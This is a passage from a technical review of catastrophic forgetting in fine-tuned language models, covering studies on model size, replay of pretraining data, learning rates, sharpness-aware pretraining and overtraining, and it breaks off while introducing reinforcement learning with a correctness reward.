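| 7.1 billion | 33.1 | 25.6 | 48.8 | 33.1 | 66% |

Both tests offer four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. On MMLU, every model ended close to that level, and the largest fell furthest because it started highest, as Luo and colleagues also suggest. In reading comprehension, the largest model lost 15.7 points and the smallest lost 9.5, but the largest lost a smaller share of its above-chance score than any of the other three.

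The same problem affects the finding that fine-tuning reduced social bias. The 7.1-billion-weight model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 65.8% of pairs initially and in 60.6% after the last task. A model with no preference would score 50%, so the drop may be the same drift towards chance.

The training data also made a difference. Alpaca is a version of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA that had already been trained on 52,000 varied instructions. After the five tasks, it scored 29.9 on MMLU and LLaMA scored 24.1, although they had started only two points apart. Luo and colleagues also tried mixing 10,000 of Alpaca's instructions into the five tasks. This reduced LLaMA's loss on the MMLU humanities questions, where its score fell from 34.7 to 30 instead of 26.8. BLOOMZ, however, forgot more than BLOOM, the model it was made from, perhaps because it started with higher scores. Luo and colleagues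 tried only one order of tasks and took their learning rates from earlier work, so they could not tell how much of the forgetting came from those choices.

### Why studies disagree about model size

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, had already reached the opposite conclusion. They taught pretrained image classifiers to tell apart five kinds of object, and then five others. A model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. For each size they tried many learning rates and stopping points and compared the best trade-offs between the two tasks, so large models did not have to use settings that suited small ones. Their preliminary evidence on language models also suggested that larger models forget less.

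Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used the same kinds of task as Luo and also found more forgetting in larger models. They used LoRA to train Qwen 2.5 instruction-tuned models on 1,000 examples of one task at a time. The 1.5-billion-weight model lost an average of 9.3 points across six general benchmarks, and the 14-billion-weight model lost 20.9. The larger model's higher starting score does not fully explain the difference, since it also lost a larger share of its score (31%, compared with 19%). After training, it scored lower than the 1.5-billion-weight model had before training.

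But all four sizes used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which Riemer and colleagues had picked in trial runs on the 3-billion-weight model. Developers usually train larger models at lower rates, so this rate may have been too high for the largest. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found that a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model forgot catastrophically at one setting and far less at another, so a comparison at a single setting is weak evidence about the effect of size.

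Larger models may also forget more because they learn more from the same data. Kalajdzievski (2024) proposed this in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, after fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model with LoRA on either instructions or recent news articles. The study measured forgetting by how badly the fine-tuned model predicted the starting model's choices of next token on Wikipedia text. Forgetting rose almost linearly as the fine-tuning loss fell. On the instruction data, it rose by about 0.17 for each 0.1 drop in loss. Forgetting and fine-tuning loss both followed power laws in the number of trained weights and the number of steps.

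Kalajdzievski inferred that larger models forget more mainly because they reach a lower fine-tuning loss, but the experiments varied the rank of the LoRA matrices, not the size of the underlying model. The experiments also showed how benchmark scores can hide forgetting. After 200 steps on the instruction data, accuracy on a set of science questions had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave a different answer from the starting model on about a third of the questions.

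Model sizes can be compared more fairly by stopping every model at the same fine-tuning loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) did this with small models pretrained on educational web pages and fine-tuned on mathematical text. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. But they had reached that loss with fewer pretraining tokens, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of size from that of pretraining length. In translation, *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also reports much less forgetting in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights than in one with 0.5 billion. Across released models, however, *CapTrack* (2026) finds no consistent relation between size and forgetting.

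The controlled results suggest that a larger model loses less of its general capabilities than a smaller one when both learn the same amount and the larger model is trained at a suitable learning rate. When both are trained with the same settings, the larger model can still lose more.

### A scaling law for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured on a larger scale how forgetting varies with model size, the amount of fine-tuning data and replay. They pretrained five models, with between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights, on 100 tokens of web text per weight. They then fine-tuned every weight of each model on text from 12 domains, including legal opinions, emails, code and mathematics. For each domain they used five amounts of data, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and five levels of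 replay, with pretraining text making up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the mix. Testing every combination took 1,500 fine-tuning runs.

As a run went on, the loss on held-out text from the new domain fell and then rose again as the model overfitted. Bethune and colleagues took each model at the lowest point of that curve and measured its loss on pretraining text. One formula fitted the results:

$$L_{\text{pt}} = L^{0}_{\text{pt}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

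L_pt is the pretraining loss after fine-tuning, and L⁰_pt is the loss before it. D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of weights, and p is the fraction of pretraining data in the mix. The other five symbols are positive constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted separately for each domain. A times the fraction is the part of forgetting that depends on data, model size and replay.

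More fine-tuning data causes more forgetting. Ten times as much data multiplies the middle term by about 1.3 for Wikipedia and 2.8 for mathematics. Bethune and colleagues explain that a model with more data takes more steps to reach its best validation loss, so it drifts further. Their experiments therefore measure the combined effect of extra data and longer training.

Replay works in the formula as if it enlarged the model. For legal text B is 263 and α is 0.78, so with 1% replay the factor 1 + Bp is 1 + 263 × 0.01 = 3.63. The forgetting term is then the same as for a model 3.63 times larger. Raising 3.63 to the power 0.78 gives 2.7, and the term shrinks by that factor. The same calculation for other domains gives:

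| Fine-tuning domain | B | α | 1 + Bp at 1% replay | Forgetting term shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.53 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Legal opinions | 263 | 0.78 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Enron emails | 1,560 | 0.46 | 16.6 | 3.6 |
| GitHub code | 1,512 | 0.61 | 16.1 | 5.5 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 1,849 | 0.74 | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| DeepMind mathematics | 9,135 | 0.74 | 92.4 | 28 |

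The mathematics set consists of short exercises that look very little like web pages, and it did the most damage without replay. For the smallest model and 30 million tokens of these exercises, the fitted constants give a forgetting term of about 1.8, enough to cut the average probability of each token of web text by more than 80%. With 1% replay, the term falls to 0.06. Without replay, it would still be 0.14 for a model 31 times larger.

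Bethune and colleagues say in summary that 1% of pretraining data prevents forgetting. This is nearly true for mathematics, but more than a third of the forgetting term remains for legal text. The constant E, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain, remains however much pretraining data is used. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ended at a very low rate, and fine-tuning at a higher one undoes some of the benefit of that low rate, even when all the data are pretraining text.

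The evidence on replay is stronger than the evidence on size, because Bethune and colleagues varied the amount of replay within each model. They fine-tuned each model at one thirtieth of its peak pretraining learning rate, which was 10⁻³ for the three smaller models and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the two larger ones. The larger models were therefore fine-tuned at 30% of the smaller models' rate, and some of the protection attributed to size in the formula may come from this lower learning rate.

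The formula also predicts total loss better than it predicts small amounts of forgetting. When Bethune and colleagues fitted it to models of up to 334 million weights, it predicted the pretraining loss of the two larger models with an average error of 0.83%. At a loss of 3, that error is about 0.025, slightly more than the forgetting term of about 0.023 for the largest model on 30 million tokens of legal text.

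Forgetting here means a rise in pretraining loss, which does not directly measure lost skills. In the runs without replay, that loss rose throughout training, so continuing past the best validation loss would cause more forgetting than the formula predicts. The fine-tuning data were continuous text, with no separate prompts and responses.

### Why a small dose is enough

Mixing in a fraction p of old data changes the expected loss to

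$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-p)\,L_{\text{ft}} + p\,L_{\text{pt}}$$

where L_ft is the loss on the fine-tuning data. The second term is what the ordinary objective lacks, a penalty for getting worse at old text. In the two-weight model, where fine-tuning alone ended at (1.6, 0.8) and spoiled the old answer, the mixed loss is zero only at (1, 1.25), which fits both examples. This holds for any p above zero. The dose affects only how fast training gets there. At 1%, plain gradient descent first heads for roughly (1.6, 0.8), then slides towards (1, 1.25) over hundreds of steps.

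The absolute amount of old text can also be small. In one run with 1% replay, the model had replayed only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text when it reached its best validation loss, after about 1,800 steps. Bethune and colleagues also limited the smallest model's supply of replay text to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. A small supply was enough for short runs. Long runs repeated the same passages so many times that the model began to overfit them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

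Replay does little harm to performance on the new task and can even improve it. In Bethune's runs, replay hardly changed the best loss on the new domain, and sometimes lowered it when fine-tuning data were scarce. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) studied this benefit in models with 150 million weights and 4 million tokens of target data. With the best amount of replay, a model did as well on the target domain as a model without replay would have done with up to 1.87 times as much target data. This factor was largest for instruction data and smallest for code, at 1.09.

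Kotha and Liang then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion weights, and replay improved success at web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2%. They suggest that replay makes early fine-tuning more stable and keeps the model from overfitting a few noisy examples. Replay still can't replace pretraining on data from the target domain. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models with such pretraining kept their advantage at every level of replay.

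### Replay without the original data

Most developers who release a model's weights do not release its pretraining data, so anyone else who wants to replay old data during fine-tuning has to use similar text from elsewhere or text that the model generates.

Riemer and colleagues added passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, to the fine-tuning data. With one passage for every training example, average forgetting across the four Qwen models fell from 15.4 points to 5.4, and the gain on the new tasks hardly changed. They also tried a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on the fine-tuning inputs close to those of the starting model. A weak penalty combined with replay cut forgetting to 2.8 points without reducing the gain on the new tasks. A penalty ten times stronger eliminated forgetting but reduced that gain from 2.5 points to 1.5.

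Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the starting model, sampled text from it without any prompt, and used the samples as replay data. In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million weights learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on each earlier task, but mixing in samples of the earlier tasks prevented any loss.

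They also compared two ways of using the replay text. The first treats it as ordinary training data, with the next-token loss. The second penalises the KL divergence from the starting model's predictions to those of the model in training, at every position in the text. Both add a replay loss to the fine-tuning loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

The choice between the next-token loss and the KL penalty matters most when the text comes from elsewhere. Suppose a substitute passage contains the earlier sentence about the room, ending in "vast". The starting model gives "huge", "enormous" and "vast" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the next-token loss pushes it towards "vast" before it has forgotten anything. The gradient of the KL penalty is the model's current probabilities minus its starting ones, so it is zero at first. If fine-tuning later shifts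 the probabilities to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the gradient becomes −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and a step against the gradient moves the probabilities back towards their starting values. The KL penalty uses the passage only as context for comparing the two models, so the passage's wording matters much less.

On text sampled from the starting model, the two losses have the same gradient on average. In this example, the next word would be "huge" in 70% of the samples, "enormous" in 20% and "vast" in 10%, so on average the samples would match the starting probabilities. But each sample contains only one of these words, so the next-token gradient is noisier.

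Marek and colleagues tested both losses on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with about a billion weights. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. The model produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical paper or a Python program, when given only the marker that opens a document. For comparison, they used pretraining data from OLMo 3 because Llama's is not public.

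Standard fine-tuning taught the model Verilog but lowered its benchmark scores. The KL penalty removed almost all of that forgetting, and worked equally well with OLMo text and with self-generated text. Training on OLMo text with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model was in effect learning another new distribution.

This conflicts with the results of Riemer and colleagues, who found that the next-token loss on substitute text worked well. They also found self-generated examples too uniform to help much. The two groups used different models and text, and differed in whether they trained all the weights, so the reason for the conflict is unclear. The KL penalty on replay text looks like the safer choice because it depends less on finding a close match to the original data. Some developers combine sources. For example, *Jupiter-N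 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of the starting model's original post-training data and text generated by that model.

Replay also did better than restricting the update in an experiment by Marek and colleagues. They pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. The KL penalty gave the least forgetting, whether it used real or self-generated text. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. However, LoRA might have done better with a tuned learning rate, because all the methods used 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the rate that Riemer and colleagues chose for LoRA.

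### The capacity limit

Replay works in the two-weight model because one setting of the weights fits both tasks. Suppose instead that the model has a single weight w and predicts w times its input. If the old example maps 1 to 1 and the new one maps 1 to 2, no value of w fits both. Training on a mix of the two leaves w between 1 and 2, and more replay moves w closer to 1, which improves the fit to the old example at the expense of the new one.

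Marek and colleagues found a similar limit in a language model with 6 million weights. By earlier estimates, transformers can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, which is at most 3 megabytes for this model. They pretrained it on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight, then fine-tuned it on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. Whatever the strength of the penalty, any improvement in Spanish made the model's English worse. A model of the same size pretrained on only 20 tokens per weight improved in Spanish and kept its English.

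The lightly trained model started out worse at English, so it had less ability to lose. But Marek and colleagues also pretrained small models on both languages from the start, until they stopped improving, and these models could not reach a low loss on both at once. Fine-tuning can't have caused that, so limited capacity is a more plausible explanation for the first result too. When they compared models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones reached a fixed loss on Spanish with less damage to their English. Under a strong penalty, the smallest and most heavily trained models failed to reach that loss within 100 epochs.

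Limited capacity may not be the whole explanation, since long pretraining could also make a model's weights more fragile. Marek and colleagues judged capacity from model size and pretraining loss, without measuring how much information the weights held. Apart from the 205-million-weight model and Llama, their models had at most 46 million weights. The limit could still matter in practice, because developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run. The billion-weight Llama evidently had enough spare capacity to learn Verilog, but that was only one new skill.

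## Experiments on learning rate and length of pretraining

Most of the experiments on data, model size and replay fixed the learning rate in advance. Changing the rate can greatly alter how much a model forgets while hardly affecting its performance on the new task. The damage from a given rate also depends on the starting model, because long pretraining seems to make the weights more fragile.

### A learning rate five times lower

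Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned models on two specialised tasks at which open models do poorly. In one, the model reads a note about a patient and calculates a clinical quantity, such as a risk score. In the other, it judges how well a product matches a shopping query. On each task they trained for 20 epochs at several learning rates and kept the checkpoint that did best on the new task. They then tested general performance, averaging scores for instruction following, school maths and coding. (The average for Gemma leaves out coding, where its score was too low to be informative.) On the medical task, two of the rates gave these scores, in percent:

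| Model | Medical task, rate 10⁻⁶ | Medical task, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, models trained at the lower rate scored 2.4 points lower on the medical task but retained 31 points more of their general performance. Gemma was an exception, scoring slightly higher on the medical task as well. Lin and colleagues point out that many earlier reports of severe forgetting came from runs at 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

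The learning rate can also be too low. When a 7-billion-parameter coding model was trained on mathematics, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best trade-off, while 5 × 10⁻⁷ held back learning. Low rates also require more training. At 10⁻⁶, Gemma reached its best medical score only around the twelfth epoch.

Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model trained to call software tools. The version with the best tool-use score beat one trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches by only 1.03 points, but scored 9.27 points lower than it across nine categories of prior capabilities. Their main findings also held for a model with 14 billion weights.

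Bar-exam questions were harder to learn without forgetting. The best setting gained 23.3 points on the exam and lost 9.9 points elsewhere, while settings that lost no more than 3 points elsewhere gained at most 7.3. Longer training only partly made up for a lower learning rate, since three epochs at a low rate still gained less than two epochs at a higher one.

The size of the loss also depends on the test. Joshi and colleagues found that most of it was in tasks where the model writes out an answer, such as coding and mathematics, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. Lin and colleagues also saw less damage on multiple-choice tests, so a study that uses only such tests may miss much of the learning rate's effect.

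### Step size and low-probability tokens

Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for small steps. They model an update as moving the model's next-token distribution q part of the way towards the data's distribution p, so that the new distribution is proportional to q^(1−λ) p^λ. The step size λ is between 0 and 1, and a lower learning rate makes it smaller. If fine-tuning has to reduce the loss on the new data by Δ, the loss on old data rises by at most

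$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first, so the bound leaves room for some forgetting at any learning rate. It is also only an upper bound, and lowering it does not prove that forgetting falls. The update rule is a stand-in for SFT, and the proof assumes that only a few tokens need large corrections.

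Those few tokens have a large influence on the bound because both constants grow with the size of the corrections to low-probability tokens. For a fixed tolerance of forgetting, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of such tokens per example, so four times as many tokens would halve the step. This fits a result from the shopping task, where a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ did about as well as 10⁻⁶ when the target outputs contained only the label, without any written reasoning.

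Lin and colleagues therefore proposed token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which multiplies each token's loss ℓ by a weight w. They derive the weights by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\ell_i + \tau\sum_i w_i\log w_i$$

with the weights summing to one. The first term favours easy tokens, and the second keeps the weight from piling up on a few of them. The solution is proportional to e^(−ℓ/τ), which for a token with probability p is p^(1/τ). In training, they use p^(1/τ) itself as the weight. At τ = 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and one with probability 0.1 gets 0.01, which is also the minimum they allow.

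The adaptive method resets τ for every batch to the median of the examples' average losses. Hard tokens gain weight as the model learns to predict them. Fixing τ at 1 suppressed these tokens too strongly. Qwen3 then never scored above 21.7% on the medical task at the higher learning rate, compared with 58.3% when τ was adaptive.

At the higher rate, TALR raised average general performance from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the medical score from 55.8% to 54.2%. Plain SFT at the lower rate scored much higher on general performance, at 69.2%, and nearly the same on the medical task, at 53.4%. At the lower rate, TALR raised general performance by 2.5 points but lowered the medical score by 3.3 points. Lin and colleagues also tested LoRA, a penalty on moving the weights, averaging the fine-tuned and starting weights, and reweighting whole examples. They conclude that no method completely eliminates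 the trade-off.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound on the forgetting in one training step. The bound is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the batch's loss, and at a constant learning rate it is usually highest early in fine-tuning. The proposed schedule, FINCH, sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the loss, so a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1. Unlike TALR, FINCH leaves the relative weight of tokens within a batch unchanged.

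### Catastrophic overtraining

A learning rate that does little harm to one checkpoint can do more harm to a later checkpoint of the same model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each on conversations with an assistant. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint to get the best result on the new task.

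Before fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining always scored better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did only as well as a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. When they fine-tuned the checkpoints to handle images, longer pretraining kept improving the new skill, but some prior capabilities declined.

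OLMo models with 7 billion weights showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with well over 2,000 for the smaller model. The effect might appear in the larger model after longer pretraining, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) gives some independent support. It reports that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on maths problems, so a small disturbance during training is more likely to lead the model to a different solution. This kind of stability is related to forgetting, but it does not measure lost abilities.

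The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the effect of longer pretraining is confounded with that of a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Each model had its own schedule, which ended at a learning rate of zero.

### Progressive sensitivity and the U-shaped curve

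Springer and colleagues first added random Gaussian noise to the weights, a simpler modification than fine-tuning, and measured the change in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on web text. For noise of a fixed size, the increase in perplexity grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens, an effect they call progressive sensitivity.

In the curvature expansion, the first-order term averages to zero for this test, because random noise is as likely to point up the slope of the loss as down it. If the noise has equal variance in every direction, the second-order term averages to half that variance times the sum of the curvatures. Progressive sensitivity therefore suggests that longer pretraining leaves the model in a more steeply curved region of the loss.

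After a disturbance, a model's loss is its original loss plus the damage. As pretraining continues, the original loss falls more and more slowly, while the damage keeps growing. The invented numbers below illustrate this for four pretraining budgets. In them, halving the disturbance cuts the damage to a quarter, as it would under the quadratic approximation.

| Pretraining budget | Loss before | Damage | Loss after | Loss after half the disturbance |
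|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.50 | 0.04 | 3.54 | 3.51 |
| Medium | 3.30 | 0.08 | 3.38 | 3.32 |
| Long | 3.20 | 0.16 | 3.36 | 3.24 |
| Very long | 3.15 | 0.32 | 3.47 | 3.23 |

With the full disturbance, the loss follows a U-shaped curve, falling until the third budget and then rising. At first, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighs the added fragility. From the third budget to the fourth, extra pretraining lowers the original loss by 0.05 but increases the damage by 0.16. With half the disturbance, the loss is still falling at the fourth budget, so any turning point comes later.

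Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. At a fixed learning rate, later checkpoints lost more of their ability to predict web text, and the turning point came earlier at higher rates. Even when the rate was tuned for the new task, the loss on web text eventually rose with longer pretraining for four of the six fine-tuning tasks, and the loss on the new task itself rose for two. Springer and colleagues explain that a lower rate can compensate for fragile weights, but only if the best rate for the new task also falls fast enough as pretraining gets longer. An even lower rate can delay the turning point, but the model then does worse on the new task.

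They also show how useful learning can add fragility in a two-layer linear network. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss. But each layer also amplifies noise in the other, and for a network of width d with noise of variance γ² in both layers, the new feature adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss. The net change is

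$$\sigma\,(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)$$

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy network's loss by 3, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Late in pretraining only weak features are left to learn, so further training makes the noisy network worse. Springer and colleagues proved a similar result for fine-tuning when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks differ enough. Penalising movement away from the starting weights delays the decline but makes the network learn the new task less well.

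The damage also depends on how training moves to the new data. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. Both constant replay of pretraining text and a gradual switch from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss made overtrained checkpoints forget less than they did under ordinary fine-tuning, while performance on the new task stayed strong.

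### Forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss

Rofin and colleagues found that models fine-tuned at higher learning rates scored lower on general tests than models fine-tuned to the same loss at lower rates. They trained their four one-billion-weight models at a range of constant rates, after a short warm-up, and tracked general performance as the fine-tuning loss fell. Since the models they compared were the same size and fit the new data equally well, neither learning more from that data nor a shortage of capacity explains the extra forgetting at higher rates.

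The comparison uses loss on the training examples, which measures how well the model fits them but not how well it would handle new ones. Rofin and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found the best balance between forgetting and performance on the new task.

They also measured how much fine-tuning changed the models' internal representations. At each layer, a model represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. They found the directions in which these vectors vary most, before and after fine-tuning, and calculated the average angle between the two sets of directions. An angle of zero means the main directions have not moved. At equal fine-tuning loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles. In Gemma 3, the angles closely tracked a separate measure based on sparse autoencoders, which are tools for finding interpretable features inside a model.

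To find out why, they looked at the first 100 steps of fine-tuning, when most of the difference between learning rates arises. For each step, they moved the weights gradually from their old values to their new ones and recorded the angle and the loss along the way. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance, but the loss fell by less and less.

Suppose a step of size s rotates the representations by s units and lowers the loss by 2s − s². A step of size 1 lowers the loss by 1, so reducing it by 3 takes three steps and 3 units of rotation. A step of size 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.75, so the same reduction takes four steps but only 2 units of rotation. As the steps get smaller, the total rotation approaches 1.5 units. The example assumes that every step has the same effect and that the rotations add up, which may not hold in real training.

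The angles and the general scores both change with the learning rate, so the two are correlated. But Rofin and colleagues did not rotate the representations independently to test whether rotation alone causes forgetting.

They reproduced the effect of the learning rate in a diagonal linear network, where the weight on each feature is the product of two trainable numbers. The network starts with the features of an old task, and the new task uses only some of them, along with some others. There are fewer training examples than features, so many combinations of weights fit the new data perfectly. Training with small steps and training with large steps both fitted the new data almost perfectly, but small steps kept many of the old task's features, while large steps erased many of those that the new task didn't need. This shows that step size alone can produce this kind of forgetting, but the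 network had only 100 features, so the result doesn't show how much step size contributes to forgetting in a transformer.

### From learning-rate decay to sharpness

Rofin and colleagues then proposed that progressive sensitivity arises because lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes the model sharper, and a sharper model forgets more when fine-tuned.

The argument for the first link comes from gradient descent. In a direction with curvature h, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the model leaves the region. A high learning rate therefore keeps gradient descent out of very sharp regions. In many networks, sharpness climbs to about 2/η and stays close to it. Reducing η to a tenth raises that limit tenfold, so sharpness can increase as developers lower the rate.

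Calculating the largest curvature of a big model takes too much computation, so Rofin and colleagues added slight noise to the weights and measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and noisy models. On a model with 14 million weights, this estimate closely followed the true sharpness. But the estimate is similar to the noise test that Springer's group used, so finding that "sharpness" rises with sensitivity to noise partly restates the earlier result.

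Estimated sharpness rose during the pretraining of five language models. SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 billion, were the most informative because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply as the rate decayed. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning and the rotation of the model's representations both jumped at the same point.

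The timing suggests that learning rate decay causes sharpness, but other things can change in the same phase. OLMo 2's developers, for example, switched to a different data mix as they lowered the rate. Rofin and colleagues tried to test the effect of decay directly by continuing the pretraining of SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness changed in much the same way in both runs, falling slightly. Rofin and colleagues suspect that this was due to their substitute pretraining data or the short run, and they acknowledge that their evidence does not establish that decay causes sharpness.

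Springer's small models all finished pretraining at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more fragile. The final learning rate therefore can't be the whole explanation, although longer schedules also include more steps at low rates.

### Pretraining for lower sharpness

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the account by changing pretraining. They pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on five datasets at a wide range of learning rates. The range of rates let them compare forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss without depending on a single rate.

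Their main method was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

At each step, SAM moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most. It calculates the gradient there, returns to the original weights and updates them using that gradient. This roughly doubles the computation per step.

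For the 60-million-weight model with the longest pretraining, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. SAM's advantage was smallest for instruction data, perhaps because that data was most similar to the pretraining text. SAM models also forgot less than ordinary models with the same loss before fine-tuning, so slower pretraining does not fully explain the advantage.

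Watts and colleagues also varied the pretraining learning rate in 60-million-weight models trained on 192 billion tokens. Higher peak rates reduced forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss, even when they made the model worse before fine-tuning. Shortening the final phase of pretraining, when the rate decays, also reduced forgetting. A decay lasting 20% of pretraining gave the best model before fine-tuning, but the shortest they tried, 5%, gave the best trade-off between fine-tuning loss and forgetting. Because the number of tokens was fixed, these results are much stronger evidence that decay increases forgetting than the timing in SmolLM3 is, though only for very small models.

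Using SAM only during the decay kept much of its benefit and added about 10% to pretraining compute. Watts and colleagues tested this on a released OLMo 2 model with a billion weights, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 50 billion tokens with either SAM or the usual optimizer. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version had a slightly lower average benchmark score (42.9 against 43.2). After fine-tuning to the same loss, it had forgotten 31% less on one maths dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on instruction data. SAM didn't reduce forgetting on music data.

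To check whether lower curvature explained the benefit, they measured the curvature of the pretraining loss along the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the weights. This curvature rose with longer pretraining and was lower in models trained with SAM or at higher peak learning rates. The role of direction may also explain why Joshi and colleagues could not tell from the size of the weight changes alone which runs forgot most.

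But curvature predicted forgetting only roughly. The quadratic approximation usually overestimated forgetting, and the error grew with longer pretraining and higher fine-tuning rates, the conditions in which forgetting is worst. Watts and colleagues made these measurements only on models with 60 million weights, fine-tuned on code. Their billion-weight experiment shows that SAM can reduce forgetting at that scale, but it doesn't show that lower curvature is the reason.

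## Comparisons with training on the model's own outputs

Several research groups have concluded that SFT causes forgetting because its target outputs are off-policy. Their main evidence is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs, caused much less forgetting in their experiments. When other researchers later repeated some of these comparisons with gentler SFT settings, much of the difference disappeared.

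### Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs prompts and a way to score answers, but no target outputs. In the form these studies use, the model samples several answers to each prompt, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training makes the rewarded answers more probable. The most common algorithm, GRPO, calculates each answer's advantage by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward for that prompt's answers, and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect.

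The RL loss weights each answer's log-probability by its advantage:

$$ L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

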